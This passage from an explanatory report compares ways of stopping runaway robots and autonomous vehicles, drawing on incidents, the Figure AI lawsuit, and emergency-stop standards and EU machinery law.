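Suppose the 35-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.7 to 0.3 metres in two seconds (an illustrative figure). Its motors absorb about 137 joules on the way down. The remaining 103 joules stay as gravitational potential energy because the robot finishes in a stable position. The table compares this with the other options.

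| | Immediate power cut | Damping mode | Controlled sit-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the limbs stop driving | Almost at once | Almost at once | After about 2 seconds |
| What the robot does | Collapses or topples | Sinks more slowly, but can still topple | Lowers itself, then switches off |
| What must still work | The power switch | The switch and the motor controllers | The sensors, software, motors and legs |
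| Where it makes most sense | The robot is lying down, hanging from a frame or crushing someone | People have moved back but the software may be faulty | The robot is standing near people and can still balance |

The sit-down is roughly a category 1 stop and the power cut a category 0 stop. Sitting down is clearly better for a robot that has no fault but is doing the wrong thing, as Haidilao says was the case in Cupertino. It is risky for a robot with a software fault, because the faulty software may have to carry out the sit-down. A sensible design would have the robot try to sit, then cut the power after a second or two whether or not it had succeeded.

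The sit-down also requires a clear floor with nobody in the way. A robot with three people hanging on to it may not be able to bend its legs properly, and a hand behind its knee could get crushed as it sits.

Holding a robot can make an immediate power cut safer. Three people sharing the weight of a 35-kilogram robot would each take about 12 kilograms, which is manageable if they expect it. One person taking the full weight without warning could easily drop the robot or fall with it. Whoever has the phone or remote should warn the others before pressing anything.

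Robots can also fall when nobody has cut the power. Futurism's *Falling Flat* reports that a humanoid fell over on stage at an event in Moscow in November 2025, and that organisers tried to hide its removal with a black sheet. Keeping the audience at least a robot's height away protects them from both kinds of fall. It would also have prevented the trouble in Cupertino, where staff brought the robot towards the diners.

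A legged robot can fall when its power is cut, which makes it harder to decide what its emergency stop should do. ISO is drafting a separate standard for robots that need power to stay balanced.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid developer Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company neglected its emergency stops. He sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He also claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The company hopes to deploy its general-purpose humanoids around the world.

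Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes for the robots," as quoted in Gizmodo's *You must read this riveting whistleblower lawsuit about allegedly dangerous robots*. Figure's leaders at first approved a safety plan he wrote. The law firm DDG, in its summary of the complaint, reports that Gruendel later sent the leaders his concerns in writing and recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system.

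According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that Figure dropped an effort to certify its robots' emergency stop, and that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. Gruendel also alleges that a robot came within two feet (60 centimetres) of kicking somebody in the head.

The second allegation is more serious for the people in the room. A stop button can work without a certificate, but certification normally means that an independent body has checked the design, including how it behaves when a part fails. Dropping it would leave employees relying on the company's own judgement. If the controls were unreliable, employees might have had to improvise a way to stop a machine that, according to Gruendel, could fracture a skull.

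According to DDG, Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, and cited a change in direction. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that a Figure spokesperson told CNBC the company had dismissed him for "poor performance". The spokesperson also called his allegations false, according to KM Journal.

Gruendel is seeking damages and has asked for a jury trial. None of these accounts mentions a court ruling, so the claims remain allegations. Each side has an interest in its own version, and the timing of the dismissal alone doesn't show why it happened. The claims about the emergency stop should be easier to check than the company's motives. A certification project normally leaves test plans, invoices and correspondence with a laboratory, and those records would show whether and when Figure stopped the work.

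## How often people step in, and how often they are hurt

Nobody appears to publish a count of improvised stops. Cities and journalists have counted how often driverless cars got in the way of traffic or emergency crews, which is a broader category. Only individual accounts show how often a person physically stopped or moved a car.

### Counts from San Francisco and Austin

In 2023, Mission Local obtained 15 San Francisco fire department reports in which firefighters described a Waymo or Cruise car interfering with fire vehicles or an emergency scene. Most of the incidents happened that April. In the cases Mission Local describes, one firefighter used force to stop a car, smashing its window on Hayes Street. That is about 7 per cent of the reports, but the figure depends on a single case, which Cruise disputed. According to a note on one of the reports, there were also "many more incidents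 that are not being reported".

The City and County of San Francisco had larger totals. By August 2023 it knew of almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, and it thought this was probably a fraction of the real number. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Kerr (2023) gives 55 in six months, or about two a week, with five in the latest week.

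The city sorted the fire department's reports by what the car had done, such as blocking a fire station or driving into a scene, not by how the crew dealt with it. Kerr mentions police officers smashing windows to disable cars but doesn't say how often, so these totals don't show what share of the incidents involved someone physically stopping the car.

City staff in Austin log complaints from residents and other departments on a public dashboard. It listed 172 incidents involving Waymos from July 2024 to March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*. The city deemed 58 of them (33.7 per cent) to be safety issues. The dashboard's totals for all companies since 2023 are higher. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 230 incidents in early March 2026, and a later article in The Austin Chronicle reported 248.

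Those totals include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions. In the clearest physical takeover among the 172, an officer drove a Waymo out of an ambulance's way after the mass shooting in March 2026. If the city logged that case, people physically took over a car in at least 0.6 per cent of the incidents. The true share may well be higher, but many incidents end without anyone touching a car. The Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters and police officers spent several minutes trying to direct some Waymos with hand signals, and that the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff.

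The City of Austin does not validate the complaints, and it leaves out incidents that people only posted on social media (*Autonomous Vehicles*). The total can therefore include mistaken complaints, and it omits incidents that nobody reported to the city.

Two other counts directly measure people moving cars. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which emergency crews took control of a Waymo and moved it out of traffic. After San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, somebody had to move more than 60 Waymos, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. That is equivalent to about 4 per cent of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that legislators' staff counted that day, but the figure is rough because it compares cars with stops, and Waymo's own staff may have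 recovered some of the cars.

The cars in both counts were already stuck. Nobody has a comparable number for moving cars that people stopped.

### Why nobody can give a rate

Improvised stops are hard to find in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Its classifications cover the type of risk, its cause, its timing and whether it was intentional. *Incident 459*, the entry for the Hayes Street window, has no field for how the car came to a halt. According to the summary in *Incident 1543* (2026), an officer in Austin contacted Waymo and the car then moved into a garage, but the summary omits that the officer drove it there. A search of the summaries for manual takeovers would miss this case, one of the best-documented examples.

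Ordinary parked vehicles that roll away are also hard to count. Noble (2018) tried to count them in *A Human Factors Systems Approach to Exploring Vehicle Rollaway*, but the British police form for road accidents had no code for handbrake failure, and insurers said they didn't hold the data either.

Viral videos probably make stepping in look safer than it is, and news reports make rollaways look deadlier than they are. A clip of three people wrestling a robot spreads because it is dramatic and nobody gets hurt, while stepping in front of a creeping car and waiting for it to stop makes no clip worth sharing. The press is more likely to report deaths. Noble found 26 rollaways in British news reports from 2008 to 2012, a few of them abroad, and 12 were fatal. Yet when Royal Mail (2019) warned its drivers that March, it had recorded 126 rollaways among its own vehicles in the year to date.

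The companies have logs that could largely show how often people step in and how often they are hurt. In 2023, neither Cruise nor Waymo disclosed how many of their unexpected stops had impeded emergency crews, according to the City and County of San Francisco.

The counts are also rarely adjusted for how far the cars have driven. The Star reports that Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, when it was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week. Complaints could have risen fivefold without the cars getting any worse. A Waymo spokesperson told the paper that the rate of unusual incidents was falling.

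According to another company figure, quoted by the website Live in the Future, Waymo's cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California. Even if only one encounter in 500 went badly, that would be 100 a week. But most of these encounters are probably just a car pulling over for a siren, so they are little evidence of how the cars behave at a fire.

Regulations that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require autonomous-vehicle companies to report vehicle immobilisations, system failures, hard braking and miles travelled. The duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. If the DMV publishes the figures, researchers will be able to work out how often driverless cars get stuck per mile and whether that rate is falling.

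Immobilised cars, though, are usually ones that people need to move, not ones they have stopped. A taxi that brakes for a patrol car might appear in the data as a hard-braking event, or not at all if it slows gently. The DMV's summary of the rules mentions no field for who stopped a car or how. An officer who has had to block a taxi could describe the stop in a notice of a traffic violation, to which the company must respond within 72 hours. Adding one question to the immobilisation report would be a more dependable way to record such stops.

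### People who tried to stop a rolling vehicle

The best evidence of harm to people who step in comes from non-autonomous vehicles that moved off with nobody at the controls.

On 6 June 2024, a 76-year-old truck driver in Washington State unhooked a trailer at the top of a slight incline. He had set the trailer's brake but not the truck's, and the truck began to roll. He ran after it and got onto the running board, but the truck hit the side of a ditch, threw him off and dragged him. It stopped 150 feet (46 metres) from where he had parked, and he died at the scene. This account comes from a preliminary report, *Driver Dragged and Pinned By Rollaway Dump Truck* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2024).

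An earlier case from the same programme involved a 69-year-old fuel delivery driver. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Setting the parking brake would have saved him* (2013), an interlock had applied the trailer's brakes because a gate over the fuel connections was open. He got out to fix this without setting the tractor's parking brake, and the truck rolled as soon as the trailer's brakes released. It apparently ran him over while he was trying to reapply them. He was working alone, so the investigators had to infer what he was doing.

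Reaching the controls doesn't always help. In Virginia in November 2023, a 59-year-old operator climbed out of a bulldozer without engaging its safety lever, and it began to roll forward. He reached back into the cab to stop it. The bulldozer stopped, then reversed rapidly, knocked him onto its track and ran him over, according to an OSHA report described in Equipment World's *Unoccupied Dozer Rolls Over Operator*. He had probably moved one of the driving controls by accident, which is easy to do from outside the cab.

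Some people who try to stop a runaway vehicle survive. WorkSafe Queensland's *Driver fatally crushed by own truck* reports that a courier in Australia suffered serious fractures in June 2018 when his van dragged him, apparently as he tried to stop it. An August 2024 safety alert from the building-materials company Cemex UK describes two drivers who tried and failed to board a runaway truck, and notes that they could have fallen beneath it.

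Most of these workers were trying to reach a brake in the cab or on the trailer. The brake was on the moving machine, so getting to it put them beside the wheels or tracks.

People also have less time than they might expect. Suppose a truck rolls from rest down a 5 per cent slope and, allowing for some rolling resistance, gains 0.4 metres per second every second. A driver 10 metres uphill takes two seconds to react and then runs at 4 metres per second. The driver draws level after about 7 seconds and has roughly 3 seconds to open the door and climb in before the truck is moving faster than the driver. A driver who takes three seconds to react never catches the truck. This illustrative example helps explain why a runner who has almost caught up may take a desperate jump.

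### How many get hurt, and what officials advise

Larger data sets cover rollaways in general and don't separate people who stepped in from people who were in the way. Noble found that in one 12-month period in 2009–10, British employers reported 36 workplace incidents in which a vehicle rolled because nobody had applied the handbrake. One person died and 15 had major injuries. Employers have to report mainly the serious cases, so the share of all such incidents that cause death or major injury is probably lower. Noble also cites US federal figures of 46 deaths from unattended rollaways in 2008 and 144 in 2011.

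In Noble's 26 news reports, people intervened successfully three times. A driver and a bystander each prevented an injury, and a teenager stopped a rolling vehicle with a toddler inside. The vehicle's own driver died in seven of the 12 fatal cases. Some of those drivers may have been trying to stop the vehicle, but the summaries don't show whether they were, so the odds of success are unknown.

Official advice is nonetheless consistent:

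- Washington State's investigators want employers to forbid drivers outside the cab from pursuing a rollaway truck or trying to stop it.
- Royal Mail (2019) tells its drivers not to chase a rolling vehicle and never to try to stop one physically.
- Comcare, an Australian government body, warns people not to get into a vehicle that has started to roll, stand in its path or try to stop it.

The advice against stepping in is based on investigated deaths and injuries, not on a comparison of people who stepped in with people who stood back. It is still sound for most workers, who would be risking their lives to save a truck. A flat prohibition is little help with the harder decision people face when there is a toddler inside the vehicle or a crowd downhill.

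Preventing a vehicle from rolling away is much safer than chasing it. *Establishing direct and contributory factors to the uncontrolled movement*, a study by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, examined lorries that moved while drivers were coupling or uncoupling trailers. HSE reviewed incident reports, surveyed trade association members and interviewed drivers, supervisors and manufacturers. The main cause was failure to apply the parking brake. The remedies HSE identified included easily accessible controls, interlocks and cab alarms.

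### The main incidents compared

The third column of the table gives the earliest of the six steps at which a built-in stop seems to have failed, judging from published accounts. "Reach" includes cases in which someone elsewhere held the control.

| Machine | Autonomous? | Step that failed | What people did | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catering cart, Chicago | No | Reach | Rammed it with a tug | Not reported | Cart overturned |
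| CSX train, Ohio | No | Reach | Slowed it with a locomotive and climbed aboard | Just under 2 hours | Stopped; driver slightly hurt |
| Red Line train, Boston | No | Notice | Cut the track power | About 13 minutes | Stopped; driver cut his leg |
| BHP train, Australia | No | Stay halted | Derailed it | 48 minutes | Train wrecked; nobody hurt |
| MQ-9 drone, Afghanistan | No, remotely piloted | Signal | Hit its engine with a missile | Not reported | Drone destroyed |
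| Tesla, Highway 101 | Partly, if Autopilot was on | Notice | Slowed down in front of it | About 6 minutes | Stopped; driver arrested |
| Cruise taxi, Hayes Street | Yes | Reach | Smashed a window | Not reported | Stopped; cause disputed |
| Waymo taxi, Sunset District fire | Yes | Reach | Lit a flare, then got it into park | Not reported | Stopped |
| Cruise taxi, October 2023 | Yes | Stay halted | Had almost no time to act | Seconds | Pedestrian seriously injured |
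| Waymo taxi, Austin | Yes | None; already stationary | Drove it away | Under 3 minutes | Ambulance took another route |
| Waymo taxi, closed freeway lane | Yes | Reach | Shouted; pressed the support button | Not reported | Left the freeway by itself |
| Waymo taxi, I-280 | Yes | Reach | Blocked it with patrol cars | Not reported | Rejoined the line |
| Dancing robot, Cupertino | No, remote-controlled | Reach | Held it and used a phone | About 1 minute | Spilled sauces |
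| Chess robot, Moscow | Yes | Not known | Pulled a boy's finger free | Several seconds | Broken finger |

In seven of the 14 cases, the problem was reaching the stop control. This is partly due to how the cases were chosen, since people seldom improvise when a working stop control is beside them. The stopping times are more surprising, because the slowest stops were on railways, where the machines were easiest to predict, and the struggle in Cupertino lasted a minute even though three people already had hold of the machine.

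As far as published accounts show, the only person in the table hurt while trying to stop a machine was the CSX driver, who had tried to climb back aboard. In five cases, people physically stopped or moved an autonomous machine or pulled someone free from one, and none of those who stepped in was reportedly injured. Five cases are too few to show that stepping in is safe. Even if the risk of injury were 45 per cent each time, all five would pass without injury about one time in 20, since (1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05.

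## Where safety standards say a stop control must be

In half of the incidents compared above, people could not reach a built-in stop control. Safety standards have detailed rules about where that control must be, but most of these standards are meant for workplaces, where an employer decides who may go near a machine. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a standard listed under machinery law can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so most manufacturers have a good reason to follow one.

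### The general rule

ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, applies to almost every machine. The exceptions are hand-held and hand-operated machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence where its requirements differ. IEC 60204-1 adds rules for the electrical parts.

Every operator control station must have an emergency stop unless a risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary there, according to clauses quoted in *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC. The risk assessment determines where else the machine needs one. Likely places include entrances, exits and the points where people load or unload the machine.

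The buttons must be directly accessible to "the operator and others who could need to actuate them", and pressing one must not put that person in danger. "Others" could include a waiter or a passer-by, but in practice the manufacturer decides who counts, because it carries out the risk assessment. A manufacturer that expects only trained staff near its machine will probably put the buttons where those staff can reach them.

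The recommended height for a hand-operated button is between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. This suits a standing adult, but a knee-high delivery robot has no surface at that height. Its maker would have to put the button on a mast or place it lower than recommended.

The emergency stop button must be red, and any background behind it should be yellow. Neither should carry words or symbols, because someone who can't read a label may hesitate. In the United States, the electrical standard NFPA 79 reserves the red and yellow combination for emergency stops, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. People who have never worked near machinery may not know what the colours mean, and a sign beside the button could help them without breaking the rule against words or symbols on the button and its background.

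The button must latch when pressed, so that the machine stays stopped until someone resets it. The IEC (2026) standard covers only electrical emergency stop devices that have a mechanical latch. The machine's instructions must also direct people to release the button only after finding out why someone pressed it.

The emergency stop takes priority, except that it must not interfere with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. On a machine like the Moscow chess robot, it should halt the arm without preventing anyone from opening the gripper.

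The button must also work at all times. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), guidance under the older machinery law, rejects the flap stop, which is found mostly on small machines such as bench drills. A flap stop has a red button on a hinged yellow flap, and hitting the button pushes the flap against an ordinary stop switch underneath. If somebody leaves the flap open, the operator has no emergency button to hit. The guidance accepts a machine's main power switch as an emergency stop only as an exception, and only if the switch is of a suitable type and within easy reach of the operator.

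### How much one button stops

By default, an emergency stop button must stop the whole machine. A manufacturer can divide a large installation into sections with separate buttons if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Each button must then show which section it stops, and people must be able to tell easily which button goes with the hazard in front of them.

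This is harder with a group of mobile machines. If ten identical robots share a warehouse, a button on the wall could stop all ten, while a button on one robot would normally stop only that robot. A person in a hurry may not know which kind of button they are pressing. Stopping too many machines is usually safer than stopping too few in a warehouse, but on a road a stopped vehicle may block an ambulance.

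A stop circuit can fail too, and ISO 13850 sets a minimum reliability for it. One of the two accepted ways to meet this minimum is performance level c, which corresponds to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. At that rate, a robot running 3,000 hours a year has less than a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year, but a fleet of 1,000 could have almost nine. Most of these would do no harm because nobody would need the button before the next inspection, but with that many failures possible, a large fleet needs regular tests of its stop buttons.

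### A backup to safe design

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also includes the rule that an emergency stop can't replace other safeguards. In order of priority, manufacturers must eliminate hazards or reduce them through design, protect people from the hazards that remain, and warn users about any remaining risk.

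The main reason for the rule is that people often can't react in time. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker's head half a metre away will hit it in half a second, before most people could notice the danger and press a button, however close the button is. A guard that keeps the worker's head out of the arm's path doesn't depend on anyone's reactions.

An emergency stop is also the wrong protection for someone repairing a machine. ISO does not count it as a measure against unexpected start-up, which is how the service worker in OSHA's case was injured. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have a means of isolating them from their power sources, and it must be lockable where reconnection could endanger someone. IDEC recommends emergency stop buttons that each worker can padlock, so that nobody can release the button while a colleague is still inside. This is a sensible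 extra precaution, but it doesn't replace isolating the power.

European Commission guidance classes pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as protective devices, and a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop. This is especially sensible for autonomous machines, because a person may want to stop one after its sensors have missed something.

### Whose reach each standard protects

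The standards for particular machines differ mainly in who they assume will be nearby.

For factory robots, ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop at each control station that can start the robot moving, including the handheld pendant that a worker uses to program it. While someone programs the robot at close range in its reduced-speed mode, it can move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm that keeps going for half a second travels 12.5 centimetres. The worker also holds an enabling device, and so can stop the robot in two ways without taking a step. These rules keep a stop control well within the operator's reach, but other people rely mostly on the fence or sensors around the robot.

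**Driverless industrial trucks** carry pallets around warehouses, and workers can meet one in any aisle, so a stop button on a distant wall is not enough. ISO 3691-4 requires emergency stops on the truck itself and a system that detects people in its path. The detection tests use a cylinder 200 millimetres across lying on the floor, roughly like a fallen person, and a thinner upright one, like a leg. A warehouse worker who has never operated the truck can still press its button, so the standard comes close to protecting bystanders. But it doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks in public areas or on public roads.

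**Service robots.** ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things around the home or help people walk. The people near these robots usually have no technical training, so the stops have to suit an ordinary user, though much still depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly. UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It is probably the best match for a robot that dances in a restaurant.

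**Balancing robots.** ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025, and ISO has not yet published it. The hardest problem is that these robots can fall when the power goes off. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not create additional hazards, but designers have to work out how a humanoid can meet that requirement. Because ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots, it may not apply to a humanoid in a shop.

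| Standard | Machines | Whose reach it mainly protects | Public places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Factory robots | Operators and programmers | Excludes service robots there |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Anyone working near the truck | Leaves out their extra hazards |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | The user, often untrained | Covers some; revision is broader |
| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots | Users and people nearby | Covers many of these robots |
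| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing industrial robots | Probably workers | Industrial scope |

The standards therefore provide the least coverage in the places where the public is most likely to meet a machine. One reason is that factory robots have been injuring workers for decades, so standards committees have had time to learn from the accidents, whereas humanoids only recently started performing next to diners.

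### Wireless stops

Wireless stop buttons let an operator stand well back from a moving machine, but pressing one may do nothing if the unit is switched off, out of range or connected to a different machine.

If a machine has emergency stops on wireless or detachable controls, ISO 13850 requires at least one other emergency stop to be permanently available on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons. It can use a button that changes colour when active, a cover that closes over an inactive button, or a proper storage place for disconnected controls.

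IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, compares two faults in illuminated emergency stop buttons in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019). If an inactive button lights up, somebody may waste the only available seconds pressing it. If an active button goes dark, somebody may not press it. European certification bodies consider an active button going dark a minor hazard, and IFA accepts this for handheld controls. For a button fixed to the machine, however, IFA requires equally reliable monitoring of both faults. If the monitoring detects a fault in the light, it must trigger the emergency stop.

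IFA is right to be stricter about fixed buttons, because a person who needs one may have no other control. It also requires a lit fixed button to be recognisable from up to five metres away, even in direct sunlight, compared with one metre for a handheld control. IFA explains that the handheld button supplements the fixed ones and is primarily for the operator, "not for further, uninvolved persons."

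The rules for a lost connection are stricter for machines under remote control. The Machinery Regulation requires such a machine to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time (a loss-of-signal stop), but it does not set the length of time. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared would travel 1.5 metres after losing the link if it waited half a second before braking, and 8.25 metres if it waited five seconds.

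The Machinery Regulation requires that losing or regaining the connection not cause the machine to start unexpectedly. Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, a robot in manual operation must stop if its wireless programming pendant loses the connection, and restoring the connection must not set the robot moving without a separate, deliberate action.

A phone app cannot replace these buttons, partly because a touchscreen has no mechanical latch. Manufacturers can reasonably offer an app as an extra way to stop a machine, as long as one of these buttons is also within reach.

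### What EU law will require from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, still gives that date. The amendment makes the Machinery Regulation the main technical law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the relevant requirements for high-risk AI, which may include a version of the AI Act's rule on stopping such systems.

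The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that can travel and work in its area without permanent interaction with an operator, while its essential safety functions continue to work. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must operate in an enclosed, protected zone, have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both.

A supervisor may oversee the machine remotely. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate without it. This function must show the supervisor completely and accurately what the machine is doing, and alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs attention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These limits make sense because someone who checks on the machine only occasionally shouldn't be steering it.

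However, the regulation lets supervisors use these commands only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. Taken literally, this applies to the stop command as well as the start command. If the camera failed, the supervisor would lose the ability to stop the machine just when there was good reason to stop it. A careful manufacturer would avoid this problem by making the machine stop itself when the view is lost. It would be better still if the regulation applied the condition only to starting and moving the machine.

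The regulation leaves a bigger gap on emergency stop buttons. It requires most machines to have one that is "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible", without specifying to whom. But the section on stopping, which includes this requirement, does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function. The exemption dates from the 2006 directive, when a mobile machine usually had a driver who could use the brakes. The driver must still have a main braking device and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency one, but an autonomous machine may have no driver.

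A delivery robot could therefore need an emergency stop for a powered arm or lid, but the regulation does not expressly require one for driving along the pavement. The manufacturer may still have to provide one after a risk assessment or under a more specific standard. ISO 3691-4, for instance, already requires emergency stops on driverless trucks. It is still strange that the general legal requirement is weakest for driving, the function most likely to carry the machine out of reach.

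The regulation requires an unsupervised machine to give a suitable sound or light warning if a fault in it could endanger people. A bystander who notices the warning may step aside, even without a way to stop the machine.

### Would the rules have helped in the restaurant?

The incident at the Haidilao restaurant in California is a useful test of the rules, even though EU law did not apply there and published accounts do not show which standards, if any, the robot's maker followed.

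The most relevant clause is 4.3.8 of ISO 13850, on wireless controls. If the robot's remote or app was its wireless control station and had an emergency stop, the robot also needed a second one permanently available on the machine. Clause 4.3.2, on location, would require that second stop to be directly accessible to anyone who might need it. In a restaurant, that should include the waiters.

A button high on the robot's back might have worked well. One employee was already holding the robot from behind and could probably have pressed it within a second or two. Instead, the struggle lasted about a minute. A button on the chest would have been much worse. The employee would have had to reach between the swinging arms, which would probably break the rule that pressing the button must not endanger anyone.

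Either button would have been less useful to the diners, who would have had to get up, approach a thrashing robot and find the control. A wireless button held by an attendant would have been safer for everyone, with the button on the robot as a backup. Whichever button was used, the robot would still have had to stop without falling on the people holding it.

Another clause of the Machinery Regulation might have prevented the struggle. It requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Employees told the Mercury News that someone had selected the wrong dance in a tight space, which is an easily foreseeable mistake. Designers should not rely on the stop button to deal with such mistakes. They could have prevented the robot from starting its high-energy routine until an employee or its own sensors confirmed that there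 was enough room.

### Would they have helped on the freeway?

These standards would not have given the officers on I-280 a way to stop the Waymo taxi. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law, and the standards for factory robots and industrial trucks don't cover taxis. California's vehicle code requires a phone line and access to any manual override, but not an exterior stop button.

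A pavement delivery robot will probably fall under the Machinery Regulation in Europe, although it is much lighter and slower than a taxi. Vehicle law, which covers taxis, developed around a driver who could press the brake pedal, so lawmakers had little reason to require a stop control on the outside.

Even if the location clause of ISO 13850 had applied to the taxi, it would not have helped the officers. The carmaker could have complied by fitting a red button on each side, between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the road. But the officers were in their patrol cars, trying to block the taxi as it moved, so they could not have pressed a button, and getting out to try would have been extremely dangerous.

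The EU's supervisor requirement would have been closer to what the officers needed, because a supervisor could stop the car remotely, but someone has to alert the supervisor first. According to Potter, the officers did not contact Waymo, and if the taxi's software classified the patrol cars as slow traffic, it probably would not have sent an alert either.

An exterior button would have been more useful on Hayes Street in 2023, where the firefighter was close enough to bang on the Cruise car's bonnet and could have reached a button on its front or side. With a latching button, the firefighter could also have kept the car stationary whether or not it had been about to move, so the dispute over when it stopped would have mattered much less.

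### Should the public have its own stop?

There is a reasonable case for designing stops around trained operators, because a factory employer controls who enters, trains them and maintains the equipment. Someone who knows the machine is also likely to press the right button sooner than a visitor. The standards protect everyone else mainly by keeping them away or stopping the machine automatically, neither of which requires an untrained person to understand an emergency.

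The consequences of pressing the button also matter. A manufacturer can usually give a conveyor belt a stop that people can press without considering the effects. That is much harder to do for a car on a freeway, where stopping in a live lane could cause a collision, or for a humanoid with a child standing beside it. If stopping is safe only in some circumstances, there is a good argument for leaving the control to someone who can recognise them.

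This argument is weaker in public places, where there is often no fence and the nearest operator may be in another state. The automatic protection may also be the part that has failed, as when a car doesn't recognise an obstacle. The people nearest the machine may then be the only ones who know that it needs to stop, and without a control they will improvise. Boran blames the restaurant incident partly on the robot having no hard, reliable limit on how close it could get to diners. Even if that is right, the staff still needed a quick way to stop the robot once it had got too close.

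Remote staff are not always the best judges in public settings either, as the agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed. The current rules give much more weight to training, which helps people operate a control, than to being at the scene, which helps them see what is happening.

The best place for a stop control depends on the machine. A slow robot that stands safely without power should have a stop that anyone beside it can recognise and reach, since stopping it rarely creates a serious danger. A fast car needs a stop that works from a distance, because hardly anyone can safely reach a button on it while it is moving. A public button on a balancing robot makes sense only if the robot can lower itself safely after someone presses the button, or if people can press it from outside the area where the robot could fall.

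The Machinery Regulation defines an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a machine's danger zone, whether or not they are involved in operating it. The regulation currently entitles a passer-by in that zone to protection from the machine but not to a means of stopping it. For slow machines in public places, legislators could use this definition to require an emergency stop that exposed persons can reach, and apply the requirement to the machine's travel as well as to its moving parts.

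## Stops for anyone to press, stops that need no pressing, and what each costs

A stop button that any passer-by can press will halt some runaway machines, but also some that are working properly. Designers can instead make the machine halt when a person lets go of a control or a radio signal is lost, so that stopping it doesn't depend on a passer-by. They can also restrict the stop control to trained people, which prevents most mischief but leaves bystanders without one.

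### Buttons on the machine and in the pocket

The Origin One, a wheeled robot built by Avular, has two emergency stop buttons on top, one at the front and one at the rear, so someone behind the robot doesn't have to run to the front. Pressing either button cuts all power to the motors, according to Avular's *Emergency stop controller*. Driverless shuttles often have stop buttons too, but mainly inside, where pedestrians can't reach them.

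A stop button on the machine only helps people who can reach it, and nobody should approach a moving mining truck. Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) requires everyone working in the same area as the company's autonomous haul trucks to carry a handheld transmitter at all times. Pressing its button makes every autonomous truck within about 300 metres begin a controlled stop. The signal doesn't use the normal control network, so it works even when the control system has lost contact with a truck.

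Caterpillar's current product page, *Cat Command for Hauling*, gives the stop button a range of more than 180 metres. That leaves plenty of time to stop a slow truck, but less for a fast one. A truck travelling at 60 km/h and braking at an illustrative 1 metre per second squared needs 139 metres to stop. If the signal first reaches the truck at 180 metres, a person in its path has about 2.5 seconds to press the button.

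The A-Stop is unusually good at keeping machines halted. Each truck records which transmitters have stopped it and waits for all of them to send a "clear" signal, so one worker can't release a truck that another worker still needs stopped. The control room must then give the truck a new task, because it doesn't resume its old one.

One press can halt machinery across about 28 hectares, the area of a circle with a radius of 300 metres. The transmitter sends a stop signal only when somebody presses the button, so the trucks keep running if its battery is dead. Caterpillar provides a battery light and a test button that makes nearby trucks sound their horns.

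Other companies sell similar devices. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Fort Robotics launched a wearable stop in early 2026 and claims it has a range of 200 metres.

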